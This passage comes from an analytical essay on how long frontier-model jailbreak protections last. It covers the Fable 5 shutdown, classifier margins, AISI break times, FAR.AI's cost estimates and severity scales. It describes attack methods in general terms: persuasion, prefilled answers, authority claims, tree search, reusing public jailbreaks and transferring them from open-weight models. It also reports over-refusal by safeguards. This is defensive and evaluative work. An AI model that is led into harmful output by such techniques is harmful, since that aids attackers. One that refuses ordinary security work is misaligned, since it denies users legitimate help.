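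A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown wouldn't have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic's statement of 12 June gives this criticism some support. The company said nobody had disclosed a worrying non-universal jailbreak "that led to a harmful result", but three days earlier it had published AISI's finding that the institute's jailbreaks sometimes enabled several steps of a malicious task. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic meant only reports received after release, or only actual damage.

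In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Schneier (2026) described the guardrails as meant to ensure that nobody could use Fable 5 to create cyberattacks, and wrote that the restriction "was bypassed within days". Anthropic hadn't promised complete protection, and had said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's best argument is that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release any new frontier models. That standard was not applied to GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale after AISI found a universal jailbreak for it. The government can answer that Mythos is more dangerous, and the ExploitBench scores support this. That justifies a stricter standard for Mythos-level models, but Anthropic had no published standard to meet before the directive arrived.

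### Inside and beyond the safety margin

Anthropic's defence depends heavily on what it calls the safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests it believes are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, harmful requests score at least 0.7, and the developer blocks everything above 0.3. A rewording that lowers scores by 0.2 will get a doubtful request that scored 0.4 past the classifier. A harmful request that scored 0.7 will drop only to 0.5, so the classifier will still block it. With a limit of 0.6, the same rewording would have let the harmful request through. But the lower limit also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

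Anthropic distinguishes three levels of jailbreak on this basis. A minor jailbreak gets a request through that was inside the margin, so the answer is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, as Trajectory Labs did with its Firefox exploit. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. (Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating severity in more detail.)

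The distinction is useful because a count of jailbreaks means little if some only unlock help with debugging. But a margin doesn't guarantee protection, because real rewordings don't lower every request's score by the same amount. A rewording that hardly changes the score of a doubtful request might greatly lower the score of a dangerous one.

The margin also makes failures hard to judge from outside. The developer blocks some requests that it considers harmless, so when one gets through, outsiders see a broken safeguard, while to the developer a harmless request happened to avoid the block. Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block only after the model returned.

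Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June were minor. Its list mostly supports this for the Amazon report. The list classes fixing simple or known vulnerabilities as benign, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk. The margin covers much of the low-risk category. But the list also puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. By Anthropic's categories, the researchers seem to have gone slightly beyond the margin when they obtained an exploit, though it was probably of little use to an attacker.

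### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day.

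When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. A user who repeats the Amazon experiment may therefore still get much the same help, if Opus 4.8's own safeguards allow it. The classifier matters more for flaws that Fable 5 could find but Opus 4.8 couldn't.

The change caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more. False alarms had already made the safeguards unpopular. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a security research team at IBM, complaining at launch that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security. Moussouris underestimated Anthropic's ability to block the technique, but she was right that blocking it would make the model less useful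 to people fixing code.

Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had just restricted the model over safeguards that its own testers thought highly of. Anthropic later changed what it allows. According to the system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, the model will allow vulnerability discovery in source code.

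Anthropic runs its new programme for jailbreak reports on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Its announcements don't include the number of submissions or confirmed jailbreaks, so they don't show whether the programme has found anything serious. The only outside count comes from 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for weaknesses in AI systems and has an interest in a high count. 0DIN says it had 11 working jailbreaks before the one that made headlines. That number is hard to interpret without knowing whether the jailbreaks were minor, narrow or universal.

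### What the case can show about adversarial training

Anthropic repaired a classifier and announced no change to the model's refusal training. The refusal in Amazon's experiment probably came from a classifier too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they should have the same trained tendency to refuse. The researchers asked both models for a security review, and Moussouris mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. If Mythos 5 complied, the difference must have come from the safeguards around Fable 5.

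The case therefore provides very little evidence about whether adversarial training can make a model's own refusals robust. Pliny's claim is more relevant to that question. Anthropic dismissed it as a weakness of nearly all language models, which came close to conceding that refusal training doesn't stop a skilled attacker. That is consistent with the sceptics' view and with Anthropic's decision to rely on separate classifiers.

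The Amazon report is relevant to adversarial training for classifiers because Anthropic had repeatedly added attacks from its automated red teamers to the classifiers' training data, yet a plain rewording still got past them. One possible reason is that Anthropic had weighted the data towards long tasks in which the model works as an agent, which it thought would enable the most abuse, and a short request to repair some code is very different from those tasks.

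But training on more attacks would solve only part of this problem. It works best when everyone agrees which answers are harmful and the hard part is recognising a disguised request. Here the request was hardly disguised, and both defenders and attackers could send it and use the answer. A developer has to decide whether to allow such a request before training a classifier to handle it, and the government, Moussouris and Anthropic disagreed about whether to allow this one. Self-play would have the same difficulty, because its attacker and defender both learn from a judge whose rulings depend on the same decision.

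### What the public record lacks

The most important missing evidence is Amazon's report. The detailed accounts of it come from Anthropic and an expert Anthropic asked to read it, and Amazon told Axios that it doesn't discuss such exchanges with governments. Readers can't check how often the technique worked, how much the researchers had to do by hand, or whether they tried it on anything harder. The government's reasoning is also missing, because its letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the national security concern.

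It isn't clear which part of the system let the request through either. The lightweight probe that screens Fable 5's traffic may have missed the request, so that it never reached the larger classifier, or the larger classifier may have cleared it, which would be a different problem to fix. Figures for the new classifier's false alarms, CAISI's own test results and a final result from AISI, whose attack was still improving at launch, would help outsiders judge whether the repair was worth its drawbacks. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it didn't say how far AISI had got.

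It is also not known whether anyone used the technique to cause harm. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* summarises a Semafor report in which unnamed sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique. It was unclear what evidence the government had.

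## How long protection lasts after release

Fable 5 went offline after three days, so nobody found out whether its classifiers would have held for as long as Anthropic expected. More time might not have settled this, because people measure how long protection lasts in three ways. Expert time is the number of hours skilled testers need to find a first universal jailbreak. Public time is the number of days from a model's release until people outside the company have a universal jailbreak. Attack lifetime is how long a known attack keeps working while the developer patches the system and releases new versions.

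A system can do well on one measure of how long protection lasts and badly on another. Experts might need a week to break it, but if they post their method and the developer does nothing, everyone else will need only ten minutes. The best data is on expert time, and most of it comes from one government institute. There are many dated claims about public time, but few of them have been checked. Few tests measure attack lifetime, though some are quite informative.

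### Expert time

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But the effort needed to find a jailbreak had risen sharply. AISI's red teamers broke one leading system's protection against biological misuse in 10 minutes, but needed over seven hours for another system released six months later. The table lists this fortyfold rise with AISI's other comparisons.

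| What differed | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Developer, both systems recent | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Kind of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biology) | 5 hours (biology) | 30 |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) | 15 |

Protection can differ almost as much between two kinds of request to the same model as between two models released six months apart, so a trend over time means little unless the requests are about the same subject. AISI kept the subject fixed and required a high success rate from both attacks, which reached 98% and 89%. But it didn't name the two systems, so part of the rise may come from one developer being more careful than the other.

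The two attacks also involved different work. The red teamers broke the older system with a vulnerability that was already public, so the ten minutes leave out the time its discoverer spent. They had to invent an attack on the newer system, and might have broken it in ten minutes too if somebody had already published that attack.

Two searches are also very little data. Suppose that a red teamer is equally likely to succeed in every hour of work, and that each figure comes from a single search. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the newer one would have a probability of 1/(1 + 42), or about 2.3%, of lasting at least 42 times as long. The newer system was therefore probably harder to break. But under the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600, so the number 40 deserves little weight.

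AISI's later published times, six hours for GPT-5.5 and "often within hours" for GPT-5.6, don't extend the trend because they concern cybersecurity, not biology. The testers' methods have also changed. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so a defence that takes seven hours to break in 2026 may be better than one that took seven hours in 2025.

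It is also hard to get from a few specialists to a crowd. If success is equally likely in every hour, the chance that a system survives H hours of attack is

e^(−H/T),

where T is the average time to a first jailbreak. With T at seven hours, the system has a 37% chance of surviving seven hours of expert work and a 5% chance of surviving 21. Now suppose that ordinary users are a hundred times slower, so that T is 700 hours. If 10,000 of them try for an hour each, the system's chance of surviving is about one in 1.6 million.

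That is surely too pessimistic, because the formula treats a hundred hours of unskilled work as equal to one hour of skilled work. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, and many novices would presumably never manage it. People in a crowd also tend to try the same few things. The number of skilled attackers and whether they share what they find probably matter more than the size of the crowd, and expert time doesn't measure either of those factors.

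One might hope that protection would improve by itself as models become more capable. Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough not to give harmful answers. The evidence for this is weak. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of science knowledge, with their resistance to attacks from its contest with Gray Swan, and found an R² of 0.097. Differences in capability therefore account for about 10% of the variation in robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. (The contest mixed jailbreaks with prompt injection, so this isn't a clean test of refusal.)

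A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it can read an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it can't. AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. If so, a developer can't assume the next model will be more robust just because it is more capable.

### Public time

Public time matters more to anyone worried about misuse, but it is much harder to measure. A model's release date is known, but whoever finds the first universal jailbreak may not want to announce it. Many people who do announce one have shown only that the model answered a few forbidden questions.

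The table lists dated claims about well-known releases. "Confirmed" means the developer accepted the result or researchers published a test with a success rate. "Disputed" means the developer rejects the claim, and "unverified" means only the claimant's word supports it.

| Release | Claim | Time after release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | All 50 common jailbreak prompts worked | 11 days | Confirmed |
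| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with trial classifiers, February 2025 | Universal jailbreak for eight chemical weapons questions | Six or seven days | Confirmed |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Jailbreaks by at least three groups | Days | Unverified |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested May 2026 | An older model's public jailbreak worked unchanged | None | Confirmed |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Pliny the Liberator's screenshots | Days | Disputed |
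| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers' rewording | Two days | Confirmed, severity disputed |
| All leading models, July 2026 | One withheld method that works on every model | Unknown | Unverified |

The times in this table aren't comparable. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published their test results 11 days later. They used common jailbreak prompts, and R1 failed to block any of them. R1 probably had no protection against these prompts on its first day, so the 11 days mostly measure how long it took to run the test and write it up.

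Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 provides the cleanest measurement of how long protection lasts, because the starting time was known, the target didn't change, the questions were fixed, and the developer checked the winning entries. But the prizes and automated grader probably made people try harder than they would have after an ordinary release.

How long Fable 5's protection lasted depends on what counts as a failure. It lasted two days at most if any successful rewording counts. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June, but the model had been offline for most of that time. Pliny's claim is disputed and can't be used to choose between these answers.

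The July 2026 claim is the most sweeping, and it remains unverified because the method has been withheld. There are good reasons not to publish a method that works on every leading model, but a claimant could let the developers or AISI try it on new requests and report the result.

A test from the same month gives some reason for caution about the claim. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a post by the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The claim could still be true, since a different method might succeed where FAR.AI's failed. But published reports of failed attacks are valuable because they are rare. People post screenshots when a jailbreak works and hardly ever when it doesn't, so a list of public claims makes protection seem to last less time than it does.

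Undisclosed jailbreaks bias the list in the other direction, making protection seem to last longer than it did. AISI found its universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before release, and an attacker might have found the same ones soon afterwards without disclosing them.

### Attack lifetime

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when they asked plainly. They then used an unchanged jailbreak that had been posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request, and the attack took about 15 minutes.

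Two attacks that the researchers developed themselves each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. One used a claim of special authority and took about 45 minutes to develop. The other supplied the start of the model's answer and took about 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter that recognised the public jailbreak. DeepSeek could also have tried the jailbreak on V4-Pro before releasing the model. The point the researchers emphasise, that a shared jailbreak will work indefinitely on downloaded copies, therefore doesn't explain their result.

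Old attacks don't always keep working on new models. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure Astra resisted them. Software companies call this regression testing. It is probably the easiest way to shorten the time an attack keeps working, but it only covers attacks the company knows about.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides more evidence that some old attacks stop working. Franco, who runs a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Claude models with HackAgent, the laboratory's automated attack program. One group of attacks used fixed tricks, such as ciphers, split-up requests and stock role-play. In nearly 47,000 attempts per model, these succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable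 5.

Franco didn't run the fixed tricks on the newest model, Fable 5.1, but did compare all three models on two other kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacking model drafts several prompts, keeps the most promising ones and revises them according to the replies. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once, using a technique such as an appeal to authority, without seeing a reply first. Both attacks used the same 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from fraud to child safety. An answer counted as harmful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

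The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack got a harmful answer. The last two columns leave out attempts that got an empty reply.

| Model | Both attacks combined | Tree search | Persuasion | Tree search, empty replies excluded | Persuasion, empty replies excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76 | 8.52 | 3.00 | 10.13 | 3.07 |
| Fable 5 | 2.72 | 5.02 | 0.42 | 9.74 | 0.69 |
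| Fable 5.1 | 8.19 | 8.75 | 7.63 | 12.07 | 9.50 |

Attacks succeeded three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Most of the difference came from persuasion, a well-known kind of attack that had almost stopped working on Fable 5 but worked again on Fable 5.1. The individual prompts were new, so the weakness to this kind of attack had returned, rather than to any particular earlier jailbreak.

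For tree search, the difference is less clear. Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Without the empty replies, the two models are fairly close. Franco interprets Fable 5's higher share of empty replies as the model declining to engage more often. That may be right, but a refusal normally contains some text, and an empty reply could also come from a filter that stopped the answer. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, which would fit the filter explanation.

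The comparison also has a serious weakness, which Franco acknowledges. The attacking model changed between rounds, from a version of Qwen3 to a version of the newer Qwen3.8, so Fable 5.1 may simply have faced a better attacker. Franco replies that a better attacker should have raised the success rate of both attacks about equally. I doubt it, because persuasion gets one attempt and depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, whereas tree search can make up for poor writing by trying again.

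Anthropic's own tests make a real decline more likely. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, gave undesirable answers to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. The decline Franco found is therefore believable, but its true size could be far from a factor of three.

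The decline also varied by subject. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attacks about psychological manipulation, the worst result for any subject in the study. In cybersecurity, where Fable has dedicated classifiers, the rate rose only from 0.28% to 1.17%. On child safety, tree search succeeded about half as often as it had against Fable 5. A company that chose Fable 5 for its robustness would have needed to test the new version on its own subjects before switching.

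### How updates strengthen or undo protection

A patch works best against the attack that prompted it. Fable 5's retrained classifier ended the Amazon technique's usefulness after about three weeks, and the model was unavailable for most of that time. Neither this case nor the rapid-response experiments, which tested only familiar families of attack, show how long the next technique will last.

Retraining the model can bring broader improvements. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and some of the gain carried over to the smaller models that followed. 鲍 reported in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came to ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, resisted many-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts tested. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.0% on OpenAI's test of severe biology requests, up from 95.4%, but its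 cybersecurity scores were about the same as before.

But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the next release (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI responded by adjusting the point at which both models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such cards in detail, considers this a partial remedy.

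Moving that point can help in the same way as Anthropic's safety margin. It doesn't necessarily make the model better at recognizing disguised requests, and it may make the model refuse some harmless ones. The same model had also become less likely to refuse biology requests, a decline that SecureBio caught before release.

Updates can undo protection because a model's refusals and its other skills depend on the same weights. When a developer trains the model to write better code or to stop refusing novelists' requests, the changes can unintentionally weaken other refusals. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so a shift towards helpfulness may partly explain what happened there, but this is a guess.

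Customers can cause the same problem by fine-tuning a model, or training it further on their own examples. *Illusory Safety* (2025), also from FAR.AI, examined GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The first three were the strongest models that their developers let customers fine-tune. All four were vulnerable, even though the developers of those three restricted what data customers could use. A robustness score for the original model therefore may not hold for a customer's version.

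AISI sees some early promise in removing harmful material from the training data of open-weight models, but says it is unclear how precise or effective this can be in practice.

Even when the model hasn't been updated, the same attack may work for one user and fail for another. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it has flagged as high-risk. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it adds on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, but developers who use the model directly may not include them. A report that a jailbreak has "stopped working" may therefore only mean that the person tried it with a different account or different safety instructions.

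Attackers have had little time to find weaknesses in the newest models. By 5 December, Fable 5.2 had been public for 26 days and GPT-6.2 for 18. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and its announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the same arrangement as before, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Given the declines in Fable 5.1 and in GPT-6.2's early testing, neither model should be judged by its predecessor's reputation without new tests.

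### What a survival curve would need

Medical researchers have a standard way to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. The same method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, would work for public time. The estimated share of systems that survive beyond day t is

S(t) = product over days i up to t of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of systems still unbroken and under observation just before day i, and dᵢ is the number broken on that day.

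Suppose that, of five released systems, attackers break one on day 3 and another on day 10. The developer withdraws a third on day 3, unbroken, as happened to Fable 5 if only universal jailbreaks count. The last two are still unbroken after 26 and 60 days. On day 3, one of five systems fails, so S falls to 0.8. On day 10, one of the remaining three fails, so S falls to 0.8 × 2/3, or about 53%. More than half of the systems therefore probably last longer than ten days, but averaging only the two broken ones would give six and a half days.

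To draw this curve for real models, researchers would need the exact version and safeguards of each release, the date of every change, and one definition of a universal jailbreak for each subject. An independent body would have to check claimed jailbreaks, including those reported privately to developers, and record when each was discovered rather than when the press covered it. The data would also have to include systems that nobody has broken.

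Measuring protection only in calendar days would still be misleading, because popular models attract more attackers. Developers may already be able to estimate from their monitoring how many people tried to break each system and for how long. If they published those estimates, researchers could plot a second curve against hours of attack, with separate lines for experts and the public.

Tracking how long attacks keep working requires a different record, because a weakness can disappear in one version and return in the next. A trusted body could keep a private archive of working jailbreaks and rerun them after every patch and release. It could also search for new jailbreaks each time, using the same attacker for every version. Franco could start by attacking Fable 5 again with the newer Qwen model, which would show how much of the difference between 2.72% and 8.19% came from the attacker.

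## Whether making attacks expensive is enough

Nobody has shown a model to be unbreakable, so many developers now aim only to make an attack take more time or money than most attackers will spend. Sceptics doubt that this achieves much, because an attacker may be able to avoid spending either.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The most detailed public prices for jailbreaks come from FAR.AI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked leading models from four companies in June and July 2026. They started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 place the harmful request inside something else, such as a story or a document, and the others add something to the request, such as a false claim of authority, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. A program combined the techniques at random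 into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer built another 500 by hand.

The attacks had to get answers to harmful requests in five subjects, with 72 requests in each. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried every attack on eight requests per subject. Attacks that worked on at least half of them were tried on 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a subject.

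| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The first two prices are simply the bill for the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and ten versions of the same trick are really one weakness. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend before finding a first jailbreak:

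cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N/W × R

Here c is the price of one attempt. The attacker tries each attack 8 times, and a share s of the attacks do well enough to get a full test of 103 attempts, which is usually enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. N is the number of attacks available, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and R corrects for near-duplicates and equals 1 if there are none.

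Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of attacks get the full test and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per attack, which costs $1.75, and must try about 50 attacks, for a total of $87.50. The cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5, calculated this way, ranged from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cybersecurity. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives only $24 for cybersecurity, apparently because it uses the simple average.

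Biology was the exception, because the random search found no universal jailbreak there for Grok or Gemini. Grok's service blocked over 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, and Gemini's blocked at least 97%, while neither blocked any of the plain cybersecurity requests. The two weakest systems therefore did much better in the one subject where their developers had built a strong filter.

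The automated judges may also explain some of the missing biology jailbreaks. Compared with human reviewers, they missed 23.6% of harmful answers overall and 33% in biology. If those errors affected every attack equally, even a perfect biology attack would have scored only about 67% on average, below the three-quarters threshold. The counts in the table are therefore probably too low, although the judges can't have missed every biology jailbreak, because the hand-built attacks had produced ten universal ones for the earlier Grok 4.3.

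### What follows from finding nothing

Finding no jailbreaks still gives some information about how common they are. If a share p of all possible attacks are universal jailbreaks, the chance that n random attacks include none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 failed attacks, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks would work. An attacker would then have to go through at least 333 of them on average. At about $43 to test each one, that comes to $14,200.

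Timm and colleagues interpret this as 95% confidence that an attacker must spend at least $14,200. That claim is too strong, because the calculation puts a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker can pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of attacks worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a working one in the first 100 attempts, for under $4,300.

The $14,200 figure also looks doubtful. Timm and colleagues report the same amount for an attacker who gives every attack the full test and for one who drops weak attacks after eight attempts. By their own formula, the second attacker should pay far less, perhaps $1,100, when nearly every attack is weak. They also give the same $14,200 for biology on Grok and Gemini, although the price of an attempt should differ between models. It is safer to read the number as "none found". The ranking doesn't depend on it, since 385 hand-built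 attacks worked on Grok and none on Fable or Sol.

AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 don't contradict this result, because AISI's testers could adapt their attacks and see how the safeguards responded. The leaderboard excluded every method that revises an attack based on the target's replies. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest one possible.

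The leaderboard also reports no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI broke the model in six hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $1,200. The leaderboard's prices therefore apply to someone who uses FAR.AI's tools to recombine known tricks, and an expert might pay much less.

### Measuring what the attacker gets

A cheap jailbreak does little damage if it unlocks nothing useful. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that takes this into account. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

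- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different attack tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

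Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated highly. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would rate 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but the severity score for a developer's failures falls whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Attackers can then do more than before, so a falling score doesn't mean that the public is safer.

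The scale also relies on someone judging capability gain fairly, and at present the developer is usually the judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models survived outside testing. Developers' criteria are often secret and differ between companies, and their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks forbid participants to publish findings without permission. Some companies offer no proper way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

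They want developers to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Later, an outside clearinghouse would grade reports, alert every affected company and publish statistics. Computer security has had a similar body since 1988. FAR.AI tests models for developers, so Gleave has a professional interest in the outcome, but the conflict of interest they describe is real.

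Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system in November 2026. An industry-wide scale would make companies' ratings easier to compare, but the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so developers would still set the standard for judging their own failures.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises a different problem, the difficulty of scoring a jailbreak's severity. For years, US agencies used CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws, to decide what to fix first. It was a poor guide because it doesn't consider whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Severity also depends on what the model can reach, so the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot.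 The newsletter's author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to run the scale, but is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project.

### How attackers can avoid the price

The cost of finding a jailbreak falls only on the person who finds it. If one attacker spends $14,200 and shares the method with 1,000 others, the cost averages $14.20 per recipient, though the recipients pay none of it. Struppek and colleagues have already shown such reuse on a small scale by breaking DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak that someone had posted for an earlier model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, so at least one violent group may already be sharing the work of learning it.

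*Claudini*'s coding agent and the small models trained to write jailbreaks showed that AI is also making the search cheaper. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on frontier systems. An attacker who searches on open-weight models pays the target's developer only for the final attempts, and the developer sees none of the earlier ones. FAR.AI's formula counts every attempt at the target's price, so it would overstate this attacker's costs.

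The hardest problem for the price standard is that attackers can choose the weakest model. The cost they face is

min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ),

where the C's are the costs of jailbreaking each model capable of the task. Anthropic could raise the price of breaking Fable 5 to $1 million, and someone whose project Grok 4.5 could handle would still pay $58. FAR.AI's launch post makes the same argument, that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within an attacker's reach.

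The argument applies only where the weaker model is good enough for the attacker's task. For exploits that only a Mythos-level model can write, the price of breaking Grok doesn't matter. The gaps between companies also change with each release. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that a single attempt at getting help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. That is only a fourfold difference, though single-attempt success rates are weak evidence of the price of a universal jailbreak.

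### How long a guarded ability stays scarce

Open-weight models limit what any safeguard can achieve. Once an open-weight model can do a dangerous task, safeguards on closed models no longer keep that ability scarce.

In hacking, open-weight models may not take long to catch up. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models on 100 simulated websites and services with hidden flaws. In late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 12 of them, as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been out since about July. On this test, then, the open-weight model caught up within about five months. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, solved 21, one fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.

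The real gap could be larger, because safeguards may have blocked some of the closed models' work and lowered their scores, and because the ranking includes neither Fable nor Mythos. The ranking also covers only web flaws, so it doesn't measure how far open-weight models lag in biology.

An ability stays scarce until a jailbreak of the guarded model becomes widely available, a poorly guarded competitor catches up, or an open-weight model does, whichever happens first. Suppose these take two weeks, three months and five months respectively. The ability then stays scarce for two weeks. If the developer makes its safeguards last a year, it stays scarce for three months, or five if the competitor improves its safeguards too. Stronger safeguards on closed models can't keep that ability scarce after the open-weight model catches up, although the developer will have a more capable model to protect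 by then.

### Replies to the sceptics

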